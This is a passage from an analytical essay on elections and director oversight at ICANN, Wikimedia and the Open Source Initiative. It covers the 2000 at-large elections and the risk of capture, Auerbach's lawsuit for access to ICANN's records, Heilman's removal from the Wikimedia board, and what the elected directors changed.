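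In Brazil, people from government, the national domain registry and other groups campaigned for Campos in the last days of registration. Brazilians became 80% of the region's registered members, which made the result predictable. Most interviewees in Latin America said that voters had joined to support a particular candidate, but also that Campos was a good choice and was doing the job well.

Many people had expected companies to use their large workforces to take the North American seat, but the researchers found no sign of this. The winner, Auerbach, had been one of the board's harshest critics and had called for the resignation of ICANN's president and its general counsel. ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000) gives Auerbach 1,075 votes, Barbara Simons 771 and Lawrence Lessig 725. All three presented themselves as advocates for users. According to JPNIC's *Results of ICANN At Large Membership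 Election*, North America needed six counts to produce a winner, while the other four regions needed only one.

### Whether anyone captured a seat in 2000

The Carter Center's observer considered the election valid but called the integrity of the voters' list "open to question". ICANN had to accept several members at one postal address, because families share homes, so one person with several email addresses could register more than once fairly easily. An organised group could have done the same on a larger scale. The system relied on good faith and on the hope that nobody would think the seats worth the effort of fraud. Some people in Asia had apparently registered in batches, which raised the possibility that they were registering, and perhaps voting, for others. The observer found no proof that fraud had changed a result.

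The NGO and Academic ICANN Study could not establish whether determined groups had captured any of the directors. ICANN released only regional totals for turnout, so nobody outside ICANN could work out how many of Katoh's 13,913 votes came from Japan, let alone from employees of companies in the forum. The researchers thought people had exaggerated the danger, and remarked that one person's attempt at capture "is another person's get-out-the-vote drive". They saw some evidence of national efforts at capture and less evidence of corporate ones.

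The proposed remedy was more democracy, in the hope that a voter drive in one country would prompt drives in others. The events of July 2000 do not support this very well. Counter-drives work only if the people they reach care enough to finish registering. The Japanese drive did prompt others, but the main results were an overloaded server and tens of thousands of Chinese registrations, most of which never turned into votes.

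The directors' later conduct gives a little more evidence. Katoh and Campos, whose campaigns had government and industry backing, were the only two of the five who did not support the 2002 amendment to secure successors for the user-elected directors. This would be expected if institutional backing produces directors who care less about users' votes, but they are only two people, and both gave reasons a sincere director could hold.

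Katoh's seat is the closest thing to capture in this election. Employers and a ministry organised the campaign, which appealed mainly to national interest, and some of the voters depended on the organisers for their wages. Katoh's supporters may still have wanted Katoh on the board. A Japanese internet user could reasonably think that a Japanese director would understand problems that a board of English speakers might neglect, such as domain names in Japanese characters.

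### Long-serving insiders at At-Large

ICANN cited fear of capture as one reason for abolishing the elected seats. The At-Large system that followed made a sudden takeover from outside much harder, since individuals mostly take part through accredited groups. But it turned out to be vulnerable to the same few volunteers holding most of the posts for years.

ICANN's bylaws require periodic outside reviews of its component bodies. For the review of At-Large that began in 2016, it hired ITEMS International, a Paris consultancy. In their draft for public comment, *Review of the ICANN At-Large Community*, Mackenzie, Thorne and colleagues (2017) describe more than 100 interviews, mostly at ICANN meetings and other internet governance conferences, and a survey with 242 complete responses from 74 countries. They questioned people in At-Large and elsewhere in ICANN, including board members and staff.

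The reviewers found wide support for At-Large's purpose. But many people thought it was run by an "unchanging group of individuals" who sincerely wanted to serve internet users but had struggled to bring users' views into ICANN's policy work. One ICANN staff member compared the leadership to a perpetual game of musical chairs. The reviewers were wary of the word "capture", but concluded that a few volunteers held most of the roles and dominated decisions. The final report, which ICANN announced in May 2017, kept the wording about an unchanging group.

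When the survey asked people to choose the statement that best described At-Large, 58% of respondents from the board and other ICANN bodies chose one saying that its groups and individual members mainly act in their own interests. These respondents sometimes compete with At-Large for influence, so their opinion deserves somewhat less weight. People seldom have a motive to criticise their own organisation in this way, but 30% of At-Large's own respondents chose the same statement, slightly more than chose any other. Half of At-Large's respondents also thought that its groups did not adequately represent users' opinions, and only 4% fully agreed that they did.

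The figures describe the opinions of people who chose to answer. The reviewers noted that a group can pursue its own interests and still serve users, but they did not test whether At-Large's advice differed from what a representative sample of internet users wanted. Under the definition of capture used here, the review therefore provides good evidence that a small group was in control, but rather weak evidence that its aims differed from those of users.

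The rules for joining help explain how such a group stays in place. Most newcomers who wanted to work on policy advice had to belong to an accredited user group. Anyone without a suitable group nearby could found one, but accreditation took nine steps, including a review by the regional organisation and a decision by the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC). Accredited groups elect the regional leaders, so people who already held posts had a say in who joined the electorate. Only 14% of the survey's respondents thought individual users could take part without difficulty.

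Of At-Large's 211 member groups, 70 were chapters of the Internet Society, the nonprofit mentioned above for its high turnout. Chapters made up from 17% of member groups in Latin America and the Caribbean to 46% in Asia-Pacific. Close to half of the At-Large members who answered the survey came from a chapter.

Internet Society chapters make up a third of the groups and would be a powerful bloc if they voted together, but Mackenzie and colleagues did not find that they did. The Internet Society let each chapter decide whether to join, and the chapters' interests varied widely. Regional leaders rated the activity of 67 chapters and considered 42 at least somewhat active. The reviewers complained that the chapters contributed too little, not that they had too much control. The concentration still matters because future Internet Society leaders might take more interest in how the chapters vote.

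The reviewers proposed letting any individual join directly, merging the regional and central leadership posts, and imposing strict term limits. In a draft reply, ALAC (2017) said some of the problems were easy to answer or already had a remedy. For example, individuals could already join in three of the five regions, and At-Large's policy discussions were open. The reviewers had found that very few people used individual membership. One individual member told an ICANN session that it was hard to know what members were allowed to do.

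The Non-Commercial Stakeholders Group, another body within ICANN, agreed that a few people had dominated At-Large for too long, but thought this inevitable because the work is so complicated. This is a fair defence of the individuals, since ICANN's policies take years to learn, the work is unpaid, and there might be nobody to replace the veterans if they all left at once. But complicated work is also a reason to train successors, and the survey suggested that newcomers found it hard to get started, so the argument is weaker as a defence of the system.

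The final report made 16 recommendations and acknowledged that At-Large's leaders disagreed with some of them. An ALAC-appointed working party then reviewed the report with the leadership and wrote ICANN's *At-Large Review Recommendations Feasibility Assessment & Implementation Plan* (2017). The people under review thus assessed whether the proposed reforms were feasible, much as directors at Wikimedia and the OSI have assessed their own challengers. The board's final say was a real safeguard. No later independent review of At-Large seems to have been published, so the figures describe the organisation as it was a decade ago, and its leadership may have changed considerably since.

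### When a slate is representation

A slate is a group of candidates who campaign on a shared platform, as Kuhn and Fontana did in 2025 when they called on the OSI to repeal its definition of open-source AI. The OSI excluded them before the count, but their campaign may still have been an attempt at capture.

A group would have needed few votes to win a seat on a body whose licence definition affects software worldwide. Individual members cast 148 non-empty ballots for one seat, so 75 votes would have guaranteed it. Affiliated organisations cast 47 ballots for two seats, so 16 organisations could have filled one of them. A determined group could plausibly have recruited enough members to win the individual seat.

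But the OSI's reformers told voters what they wanted and who was running with them. They campaigned on a dispute that many open-source developers already cared about. No one has reported that an employer told members to vote for them. Kuhn worked for an advocacy organisation with its own views on software freedom, but voters knew this and could take it into account. If both had won, they would have held two of twelve seats, too few to repeal anything without persuading at least five other directors.

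Running on a shared platform looks much more like representation than capture. Voters often cannot tell what a candidate will do on a board, but they can learn this from a shared platform and judge the winners by it at the next election. When candidates each run on experience and good character, they are harder to hold to anything, and people whom insiders already know have the advantage.

OSI voters are not the same group as open-source users, and perhaps most people and companies that rely on open-source software were content with the AI definition, while a few hundred activists were not. This is a reason to widen the electorate, but it does not count against this slate in particular, because the same objection applies to every director the OSI's members have ever chosen, including those who supported the definition.

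Katoh's campaign in Japan in 2000 was also open about its candidate, and had far more votes behind it. It differed because employers instructed people who had reason to obey them, and because its appeal had little to do with what ICANN should decide. The comparison suggests that a campaign deserves suspicion when its organisers hide who is paying for it, when its voters are not free to refuse, or when its candidates answer to somebody else after they win. Energy, coordination and strong opinions about policy are not evidence of capture, and a board that treats them as evidence will mostly exclude its critics.

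### Which defences work

Regional seats limited how many seats one campaign could win in ICANN's 2000 election. Katoh's 13,913 votes won one of the five seats. If ICANN had filled all five in a single worldwide election under STV, the quota would have been 5,673 of the 34,035 ballots, and Katoh's supporters, voting as a bloc, would have been sure of two seats. If each voter had instead ticked five names, the same bloc, with 41% of the voters, could well have taken all five seats, since everyone else's votes would have been spread over many candidates.

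The drawback of regional seats was that some could be won with very few votes. A group needed 8,873 votes to be sure of the Asia-Pacific seat but only 66 for the African one, and each director had the same vote on the board. An organisation willing to gain influence through any region would have done best to recruit in Africa. Dividing the seats by region also did not help Taiwan or Malaysia, which shared a region with Japan.

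STV works well at stopping one group from winning every seat when several are open at once. In a two-seat election, a bloc with a third of the votes gets one seat and would need twice as many votes to win both. STV is not designed to keep organised minorities out, and it should not be, because the same rule helps small groups of users with a real grievance. When only one seat is open, as in each of ICANN's regions, ranked ballots protect only against a minority candidate winning because the majority split its votes. Boards that stagger their elections so that one or two seats open each year therefore lose much of STV's protection.

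Activity thresholds are probably the best defence against a sudden influx of voters. Voting for Wikimedia's trustees requires a record of editing, which a company cannot give its staff in a week. Even closing voter registration before candidates were named would have helped ICANN. Its nominating committee had until the end of June to name candidates, but registration stayed open for another month, so campaigners could sign people up to vote for a particular candidate. However, an earlier cut-off would also have excluded people who become interested in an organisation only when they hear of a candidate they like, as many do in ordinary politics.

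However, thresholds strengthen long-serving insiders. As the work required before voting increases, more of the electorate knows the current leaders and is used to how things are done. At-Large is an extreme case, because its leaders help decide which groups qualify. A threshold that a computer can check, such as a count of edits, is safer than one that requires a committee to approve each applicant.

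Identity checks can stop one person from voting ten times, but not ten employees from voting as their employer instructs. ICANN mailed PINs to its members, which presumably prevented some duplicate registrations but also shut out genuine members whose letters never arrived. The researchers argued that ICANN could tolerate weaker checks than a government because its directors cannot tax or imprison anyone. That argument was reasonable in 2000, but it gets weaker as the seats become more valuable.

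Some open-source foundations limit how many directors may come from one employer. GNOME's limit is 40% of the board, which on a seven-member board allows two. Such a cap is easy to explain and prevents the crudest form of corporate control. It would not have changed ICANN's 2000 election, in which Fujitsu needed only one seat and had help from many other companies. The Japanese campaign depended on where voters worked, which a cap on directors does not restrict. Companies can also support a friendly candidate they do not employ, and directors change jobs mid-term.

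Limiting the user seats' share of the board also reduces what a group gains by capturing them. The researchers recommended nine user-elected directors, to balance the nine chosen by ICANN's technical and business bodies. Changing the bylaws took a two-thirds majority, so neither side could have changed them alone. This would have protected the organisation if a hostile group won the user seats, and users if the other directors turned against them.

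Two simpler measures might have done more good in 2000 than any of these: forwarding one message from each candidate to every voter, and linking to outside groups that were informing voters. ICANN refused to give candidates the members' email addresses because it had promised to keep them private, but it could have forwarded the messages itself. It also refused to link to the outside groups. These refusals favoured organisations with their own mailing lists, such as large employers.

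It could also have told employers not to instruct their staff. The researchers recommended a code of conduct for future elections. A code would have been hard to enforce across 190 countries, but the Japanese organisers had looked for a rule before they started and might well have obeyed one.

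## What elected members may see and say

Karl Auerbach, whom North American users elected to ICANN's board in 2000, asked to see the organization's general ledger within weeks of taking his seat. It took him 20 months and a lawsuit to win access. Elected directors need information to cast useful votes, and the executives whom the board supervises hold most of it.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is control over decisions in practice, which usually goes to whoever has the information. Applied to a board and its staff, their model works like this:

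1. The organisation could pursue several projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. At least one would be a disaster, so nobody wants to pick blindly.
2. The board and the staff each put some effort into finding out which project is best. The more effort they make, the more likely they are to succeed.
3. If the board finds out, it picks the project it likes best. If only the staff find out, they recommend their own favourite, and the board accepts it because their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing. If nobody finds out, nothing happens.

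If the board has a 20% chance of finding out and the staff have an 80% chance, the board makes its own choice 20% of the time. The staff in effect decide 64% of the time (80% of the remaining 80%), although the board always has the formal authority.

The board could investigate more, but the staff might then do less because they would expect the board to overrule them more often. If each side has a 50% chance of finding a good project, the board decides half the time and the staff a quarter, but the chance that neither finds one rises from 16% to 25%. A sensible board may therefore leave much to its staff.

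Volunteer directors have little choice but to rely on staff. Twelve Wikimedia trustees giving 150 hours a year each would put in 1,800 hours, about as much as one full-time employee, and the foundation employs several hundred people. Staff also prepare most of what directors read. Under the Open Source Initiative's *Board member agreement* (2022), staff are to provide directors with agendas and briefing papers, and directors are to communicate with staff through the executive director or with that person's consent, even if they suspect the executive director is leaving something out.

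Aghion and Tirole's model treats the board as one decision-maker, but an elected member who discovers a problem has to persuade colleagues, and may want to tell voters if that fails. Rules about what directors may say are therefore almost as important as rules about their access to information.

### Auerbach's request for the ledger

Auerbach first asked for the ledger orally, after ICANN's annual meeting in November 2000, and put the request in writing on 3 December. ICANN's chief executive, Michael Roberts, replied three days later that the organisation needed to write a procedure first. Auerbach asked again in March and June 2001. ICANN presented its procedure on 2 September, about ten months after the first request, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2002).

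The procedure let the chief executive attach conditions to records that raised questions of confidentiality, legal privilege or privacy. A director who objected could go to the board's Audit Committee, then to the chairman, and finally to the rest of the board, whose decision would be binding. Auerbach now asked for a wider set of records, including some about ICANN's dealings with its lawyers. In October Stuart Lynn, who had succeeded Roberts, offered him an inspection on these terms:

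- Auerbach would come to ICANN's office in person and sign a statement acknowledging his duty of confidentiality.
- He could bring an adviser if he gave ICANN the person's details in advance and the adviser accepted restrictions set by ICANN's general counsel.
- He would see the records on paper only.
- He would have to request any copies he wanted to keep, and ICANN would consider whether they were confidential.

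Auerbach refused to sign. He accepted that ICANN could set reasonable times and places, but argued that a director had to decide for himself, within the law, what he could disclose. He offered to give seven days' notice before disclosing anything he learned from the records. Lynn rejected the offer, and the Audit Committee sided with Lynn.

Auerbach sued on 18 March 2002, four days after the board voted in Accra to move away from direct elections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, represented him.

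### ICANN's case for confidentiality

ICANN's lawyer, Jeffrey Le Vee, told the court that ICANN had never refused to show Auerbach a document, and that the dispute was over what Auerbach could do with the documents afterwards. They included personnel files and legal advice, and Auerbach seemed to be claiming a right to publish them on his own judgement. Two-thirds of the directors lived outside the United States. If one of them flew home with copies and announced plans to publish them, ICANN would have only days to get a court order and enforce it abroad, according to the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Reporter's Transcript of Proceedings* (2002).

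Other directors supported the procedure. *Karl Auerbach sues ICANN to open books, inspect financial info* (McCullagh, 2002) reproduces ICANN's reply to the lawsuit. In it, Audit Committee chair Phil Davidson said he had followed the procedure and seen everything. Board chairman Vint Cerf said management was carrying out the wishes of the whole board rather than those of a single director. ICANN also pointed out that Auerbach had never taken the final step of appealing to the full board.

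These concerns were reasonable, because confidential legal advice loses much of its value if an opponent can read it, and employees don't expect a director to publish their files. But Le Vee could not tell the judge which of the requested records were confidential, and Auerbach would have had to sign before finding out.

### The ruling and its limits

Judge Dzintra Janavs ruled for Auerbach on 29 July 2002. Section 6334 of the California Corporations Code gives every director an "absolute right" to inspect and copy corporate records at any reasonable time. Another section allows a court to set conditions when it enforces that right. ICANN cited two cases in which directors' access was conditional, but the judge found that neither allowed a corporation to restrict its directors through its own procedures. Le Vee admitted he had no case in which a board had done so. The judge also noted that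 ICANN's full board had apparently never adopted the procedure.

ICANN submitted Auerbach's voting record, which showed that he often disagreed with the majority. The judge excluded it as irrelevant, remarking that users had probably elected Auerbach because he was critical of ICANN. If dissent were relevant, a board could use it as a reason to withhold information from an elected critic.

The judge also asked whether the members of the Audit Committee had ever looked at the records themselves. Le Vee replied that staff sent directors an enormous amount of information, and that only Davidson had made an inspection request. Most boards work this way, but inspection rights matter because directors can receive a great deal of information and still see only what staff have chosen to send.

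Auerbach got only part of what he wanted. ICANN had to give him non-confidential electronic records by 2 August and let him inspect the rest at its office by 9 August. He could bring advisers, including his lawyers. He had to give ICANN ten days' notice before publicly disclosing anything from records it called confidential, so that it could ask the court to stop him.

He also did not win the right to take away copies of the confidential papers. The statute gives directors a right to "inspect and copy", and his lawyer, Cindy Cohn, argued that it grants both rights equally. The judge thought the right to copy covered relevant portions rather than wholesale copies, which a director might leave on a beach or a plane.

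An ICANN spokeswoman said the order gave Auerbach much of what ICANN would have allowed if he had signed, according to the Associated Press's *ICANN Board Member Wins Access to Records* (2002). She was partly right, since he still had to read the confidential papers at ICANN's office. But the order was also close to Auerbach's own offer, except that it required ten days' notice instead of seven. The biggest change was that ICANN had to go to court if it wanted to stop him, whereas under its own procedure, Auerbach would have had to appeal to a committee, the chairman and the board before going to court.

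The court ruled only on access, not on what the records contained. The case is good evidence that a director can enforce the right to inspect records, but no major revelation seems to have followed, so it does little to show that users learned anything. Auerbach also had little time left on the board. His lawyer expected his term to end on 30 September, about seven weeks after the inspection deadline, while the Associated Press reported that it would end in November.

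The judge refused to allow any further delay because he expected an appeal to outlast Auerbach's term. Auerbach was himself a lawyer and had an advocacy group to represent him. Most elected users would have neither advantage, and an organisation might be able to keep them from seeing its records just by waiting for their terms to end.

### James Heilman and the Knowledge Engine

James Heilman, a Canadian emergency doctor and Wikipedia editor, joined Wikimedia's board in 2015 after receiving more than 1,800 votes. The other trustees removed him that December. Their dispute was partly about a search project called the Knowledge Engine and how openly the foundation had described it.

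The Knight Foundation, an American charity that funds journalism and information projects, had given Wikimedia $250,000 for the project's first stage. The Signpost reported that the grant period began on 1 September 2015, but that Wikimedia did not announce the grant until 6 January 2016. Internal documents from summer 2015 described a "transparent search engine" and a search experience that would go beyond what Google and Bing offered.

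The Signpost's *Knowledge Engine and the Wales–Heilman emails* (2016), an opinion piece sympathetic to Heilman, published an exchange he had with Jimmy Wales that October. Heilman asked whether Wales knew that the foundation was building a search engine to compete with Google. Wales said he would not describe it that way, but knew about work to improve search across Wikimedia's sites. When Heilman quoted the internal documents, Wales replied that this "sounds exactly like what Lila [Tretikov, the executive director] presented to the board" and that the board had approved it. Heilman was confused, because Tretikov was now denying that the project was a search engine.

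Heilman objected that such systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, that the foundation had no expertise in them, that it had hardly consulted editors, and that it was telling funders something different from what it had told the board.

Wales answered that the grant would pay for working out what was achievable, that $10 million was affordable, and that the foundation could hire experts. He favoured more consultation but opposed letting editors vote on software. He saw no serious gap between what the board had heard and what the funders had heard, and suggested that Heilman raise his concerns with the board.

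They were partly arguing about different stages of the project. The first stage was modest, and Wales told editors in February 2016 that there was no overarching master plan. But the later stages were ambitious, and Wales had written privately in November 2015 that "our entire fundraising future" was at stake. Editors could not at first judge for themselves because the board withheld the grant agreement, citing donor privacy. The board released it after The Signpost checked with the Knight Foundation, which had no privacy objection.

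### Why the board removed Heilman

The board voted eight to two to remove Heilman. The Signpost reported that the bylaws let a majority remove any trustee at any time, with or without cause, and that the board at first gave no reason. Trustees later said that they had lost mutual trust. One of their specific complaints, according to The Signpost, was apparently his contact with disgruntled staff. The Signpost also described growing anxiety among employees in late 2015.

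Heilman (2016), in *Transparency*, gave a different account. He had found a culture of secrecy on the board and had argued, sometimes forcefully, for publishing information that others wanted to keep private. He suspected that colleagues feared he would publish it on his own, but said he had never done so. He also defended talking to staff he trusted as a way to inform himself.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. The trustees may have had good reasons that they could not publish, and a board does need to trust its members with confidential papers. At least one other trustee in a community seat must have voted to remove Heilman, assuming that he did not vote to remove himself, because there were eight votes for removal and only seven of the ten trustees held other kinds of seat. His removal was therefore not simply a case of appointed trustees removing an elected one.

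But the complaint about staff contact is troubling if staff were worried about the executive director. They were probably the people best placed to warn the board, and a rule sending everything through her would have kept their worries from the trustees. Boards have good reasons to stop individual directors from giving employees orders, and the Free Software Foundation's *Board Member Agreement* (2021) does this without cutting off contact. Under the agreement, directors may not instruct or pressure staff and should avoid discussing most personnel matters with them, but they are expected to meet staff at least once a year to learn about the organisation's work.

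Tretikov resigned in February 2016, about two months after Heilman's removal. His questions may have contributed, and his removal drew attention to the project. But staff unrest and the release of the grant agreement are at least as plausible explanations, so he deserves only part of the credit for holding her to account.

Editors chose Heilman again in 2017, and the board seated him, though it could have refused. His return suggests that voters did not accept the board's judgement of him, or did not think it disqualified him. But it came more than a year after the dispute, and the editors who first elected him had no say in his removal. An elected director has a right to information only while in office, and Wikimedia's trustees could remove a director by majority vote. Auerbach's lawsuit would have been much harder if ICANN's directors had been able to remove him the same way.

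### Promising to support decisions in public

Under the Open Source Initiative's agreement, directors are to disagree while the board is deliberating but then to "support publicly all Board decisions", especially those that were not unanimous. This clause led Bradley Kuhn and Richard Fontana to alter their agreements in the 2025 election.

A duty of confidentiality bars a director from revealing what colleagues said or what a legal memo contained. The OSI's clause goes further, because it also covers the director's own opinion of a decision that is already public. If the board adopts a controversial definition by seven votes to five, a director who voted against it apparently has to support it in public.

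In the OSI forum thread *What do you think of the Board Agreement?*, Fontana argued that if, for example, the OSI reviewed licences it had approved years ago, a director who thought an earlier approval was a mistake could not say so without breaking the agreement. Another participant replied that there is no board decision to oppose while a discussion is going on, and that nobody would try to catch directors out on technicalities. Fontana answered that if the OSI did not intend to enforce the clause in such cases, it should rewrite the clause to match.

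The best defence in the thread came from a former director who had joined the OSI's board in 2016. The former director described a dysfunctional board that could not properly support its small staff, and credited the agreement with helping to repair it. The writer argued that directors should rarely take disagreements outside the board, but that a divided board could publish a joint statement of the opposing views and that serious misconduct would justify whistleblowing. This is one person's account, and the board was changing in other ways too. But it comes from experience, and people who have worked for a divided committee will know how hard it is for staff to carry out a decision while directors publicly campaign to reverse it.

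Several people compared the clause to "disagree and commit", a rule at some technology companies under which employees argue before a decision and carry it out afterwards. Fontana objected that directors are not employees. Replying to Fontana (2025) in *We all know OSI elections are advisory-only*, an LWN reader compared the board to a cabinet, whose ministers defend the government's decisions in public or resign. Kuhn thought the executive director and staff were closer to the cabinet, and the board to the legislature that holds it to account. Kuhn's comparison fits better because the board's job is to supervise. Another reader pointed out that cabinet ministers get round the rule by leaking to journalists, so the public learns about the disagreement but not who is behind it.

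Fontana suggested that directors could openly disagree with a decision and still support it as properly made by the board. Kuhn (2025) put a similar idea into the altered agreement he signed. The agreement discouraged public dissent but allowed it if the director gave the board reasonable notice, tried to describe the majority's decision respectfully, and linked to any official statement.

### Candour and accountability

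Board members need some privacy. They are more likely to admit doubts, change their minds or criticise a chief executive if their words will not appear online the next day. Heilman replied that Wikipedia's editors have frank and difficult discussions in public. They do, but those discussions are not usually about an employee's performance or how to settle a lawsuit.

The reasons for privacy mostly concern what directors say before a vote, and are much weaker as reasons to hide how a director voted or to stop them explaining why. Voters need to know what a director did to decide whether to re-elect them. Under the OSI's clause, a director who fought a decision would have to speak about it in the same way as one who proposed it. A sitting director could hardly run for re-election on a promise to reverse the decision, but a newcomer who had not yet signed the agreement could.

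*Trusting Charity Directors* goes further and argues that directors elected by a foundation's members have a duty to represent those members. Taken literally, this conflicts with a director's fiduciary duty. But a director can be loyal to an organisation without pretending that all its decisions are right, and sometimes the most useful thing a loyal director can do is warn its supporters about a mistake.

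Kuhn's wording seems the better compromise. It protects confidential information, gives colleagues time to prepare a reply, and lets voters learn that directors disagree. But a determined minority could reopen every argument in public, which would exhaust a small staff. A board could reduce that risk by publishing a short dissent alongside each contested decision and asking directors not to argue the matter further in public. Other foundations already manage without the OSI's clause. The Free Software Foundation's agreement, for example, has strict confidentiality terms and tells directors not to speak to the media on the foundation's behalf without authority, but does not require them to endorse the foundation's decisions.

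### Remedies that organisations have tried

Inspection rights are in principle the strongest remedy, and Auerbach's case against ICANN showed that a court will enforce them. California law gives them to every director, however chosen, but not to members of an advisory council. Because enforcement can be slow, a bylaw could set a short deadline and require the organisation to list the documents it considers confidential and hand over the rest immediately. The judge asked ICANN's lawyer, Le Vee, why ICANN had not simply listed the confidential documents and handed over the others.

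**Independent counsel** helps directors who disagree with management about the law. Le Vee's firm was defending ICANN in a case about records that included the firm's own bills. This was not improper, but Auerbach could hardly have relied on the firm for advice about whether he could see the records. He had his own lawyers and planned to bring an accountant, which worked well because EFF took the case. An elected director without such help would need a small budget for outside advice that the chief executive could not veto.

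**Paying directors** helps them find time for board work. In 2002, ICANN paid none of its directors except its chief executive, but it has since introduced pay for voting directors. Pay makes it easier for people without wealthy employers to serve, but it can also make a director more reluctant to risk losing the seat. There seems to be no good evidence on whether ICANN's directors have supervised it better since pay was introduced.

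**Published minutes** let voters check what their directors did. ICANN's minutes from Accra record how each user-elected director voted on the future of the elected seats, and some of what they said. The Open Source Initiative's minutes from its 2025 face-to-face meeting name the people who proposed and seconded motions and those who abstained. But in the votes to appoint officers, the named abstainers were the people being appointed, so voters can learn little about policy from those abstentions. Minutes are most useful when they record individual votes on contested questions, with a sentence or two of reasons.

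**Training** helps new directors to read a budget and know what to ask for. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has one of the more concrete programmes. Its *Board of Directors Commitment Agreement* requires directors to read a guide to nonprofit boards and obtain two other handbooks, including *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Under the agreement, directors also receive past minutes, the board's voting history and monthly financial reports. The OSI's agreement promises training specifically to support directors' work as ambassadors for the organisation. It also says that directors should expect straightforward and thorough answers from staff, which would be more useful to an elected critic than ambassador training.

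## What elected members have changed

Users elected five directors to ICANN's board in 2000. Over the next two years, these directors did not change the result of any major board vote, but two of them got several small amendments into the bylaws. Their effect is easier to measure than that of most other elected members because ICANN published how individual directors voted on many contested decisions.

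### New domains and the VeriSign agreements

On 16 November 2000, ICANN's board chose seven new top-level domains, the endings of internet addresses such as .com. This was probably the decision that ordinary users were most likely to notice. The five elected directors had already won their elections, but under ICANN's bylaws (2000) they took their seats only at the end of that day's annual meeting. ICANN's *Second Annual Meeting of the Board Minutes 16 November 2000* (2000) does not list any of them among the directors present.

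They joined the board that afternoon for a second, twelve-minute meeting on who would hold the board's own offices. According to ICANN's *Special Organizational Meeting of the Board Minutes 16 November 2000* (2000), Andy Mueller-Maguhn abstained on the choice of chairman, and Karl Auerbach voted against the new executive committee, which included Nii Quaynor. Many boards seat new members at the end of an annual meeting, so the timing was not necessarily a manoeuvre, but it meant the elected directors could vote only on how to carry out the choice of domains.

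They got their first chance the following May, when the board approved contracts for two of the new domains, .biz and .info. In April they had already voted on a larger contract with VeriSign, the American company that ran the master databases for .com, .net and .org. ICANN proposed to replace its existing agreements with VeriSign with a separate one for each domain, and VeriSign would keep .com and later give up .org. ICANN's *Special Meeting of the Board Preliminary Report 2 April 2001* (2001) and *Special Meeting of the Board Preliminary Report 7 May 2001* (2001) name the directors on each side.

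| Decision | Result (for–against–abstaining) | Votes of the five elected directors | Result if all five had voted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriSign agreements, April 2001 | 12–3–1 | 3 for, 2 against | 9–6–1, still passes |
| .biz and .info contracts, May 2001 | 12–1–2 | 3 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | 9–5–1, still passes |
| Move away from direct elections, March 2002 | 14–1–2 | 3 for, 1 against, 1 abstaining | 11–5–1, still passes |
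| New bylaws, October 2002 | 15–3–0 | 3 for, 2 against | 12–6–0, passes with no votes to spare |

Ivan Moura Campos, Masanobu Katoh and Quaynor voted with the majority all four times. Auerbach voted against every time, and Mueller-Maguhn either voted against or abstained. They split the same way on smaller matters. In May 2001 the board adopted a committee's recommendations on ten requests to reconsider earlier decisions, and Auerbach opposed nine of them. According to ICANN, he voted the next month against the budget, which passed 16 to 1 with Mueller-Maguhn abstaining.

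The table suggests that all four decisions would have gone the same way without the elected directors. They could still have had some influence before the votes, if managers changed a proposal because they expected Auerbach to object. But the changes to the VeriSign agreements have another explanation. ICANN had asked its constituent groups and the public for comments, which people could submit without holding a board seat, and VeriSign agreed to improvements in response.

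An email sent as a courtesy to voters after the VeriSign vote disclosed little that they would not have learned within hours, though elected directors could also have told users things that ICANN would not. Someone, apparently Mueller-Maguhn, sent the hurried summary from Düsseldorf airport, and it survives in the archives of NANOG (2001), a group for network operators. The writer said ICANN's website would soon have an overview. ICANN posted its own report the same day, with the names of those who voted each way.

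### What two dissenters got into the 2002 bylaws

The five came closest to having a veto at the board's meeting in Shanghai on 31 October 2002, when the board voted on new bylaws to carry out the reform that ended direct elections. Eighteen directors took part, according to ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 31 October 2002* (2002), and the bylaws needed twelve votes and got fifteen. Auerbach and Mueller-Maguhn voted against them, as did Robert Blokzijl, who did not hold a user-elected seat.

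If Campos, Katoh and Quaynor had also voted against, the bylaws would have received exactly the twelve votes they needed, and one more opponent would have defeated them. A seventh vote against was imaginable, since Amadeu Abril i Abril voted in favour but said he would have preferred different reforms. But the opponents would have made an awkward alliance, because Blokzijl, who had founded the European address registry, was worried about ICANN's relations with the registries when he told CRN's *Internet Regulatory Body Adopts Governance Changes* that the bylaws had "too many holes".

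Defeating the new bylaws would not have saved the elected seats either. The old rules ended the directors' terms with the 2002 annual meeting and did not provide for successors. A united group could have used its votes to bargain for a new election but had no power to call one.

Auerbach thought that the reform was certain to pass and that it was better to improve it than to do nothing. In the end he voted no, but in his Auerbach (2002), in *Diary*, entry on the meeting, he credited the amendments with removing "some of the sharp edges". Mueller-Maguhn proposed most of those that he and Auerbach put to a vote:

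- The board unanimously added "flow of information" to the values that ICANN must respect. Mueller-Maguhn had wanted "free flow", but another director suggested dropping "free".
- It unanimously agreed that ICANN should publish the amounts its financial contributors gave, and not only their names.
- It agreed without objection to a requirement for publication on ICANN's website in the rules for the governments' advisory committee.
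- It rejected, by eight votes to seven with three abstentions, a change that would have let people challenge a decision even if they had chosen not to comment on it beforehand.
- It rejected, by fourteen votes to three, a proposal to publish officers' statements of their outside business interests. Some directors feared that officers would disclose less if the statements were public.

The minutes also suggest that Mueller-Maguhn had won a change to the draft before the meeting. An earlier version applied ICANN's core values to the board and its advisory bodies. The new version applied them to all of ICANN's decisions and actions, which was meant to cover the chief executive and staff. ICANN's general counsel asked Mueller-Maguhn to explain the change.

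These amendments pass the first test of accomplishment because the board adopted an elected director's wording that was not in the draft. The unanimous votes do not weaken this conclusion, since the board was voting on the director's own proposals. The wording also lasted, and the phrase "flow of information" was still in the December 2011 bylaws, reproduced in a litigation exhibit (ICANN, 2021). The rule on contributions comes closest to passing the disclosure test, but whether it revealed anything important depends on who gave money afterwards.

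Quaynor also warned at the meeting that the short deadlines in a new policy process might shut out people in developing countries, and the board agreed to consider this. Katoh presented ICANN's work on internationalised domain names, which use characters outside the basic Latin alphabet, and moved the resolution on it. Many of the Japanese users who elected Katoh would have had an interest in these names. A board without elected directors might well have done this work too, but Katoh's part in it is a reason not to judge directors only by how often they dissented.

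### One At-Large director among sixteen

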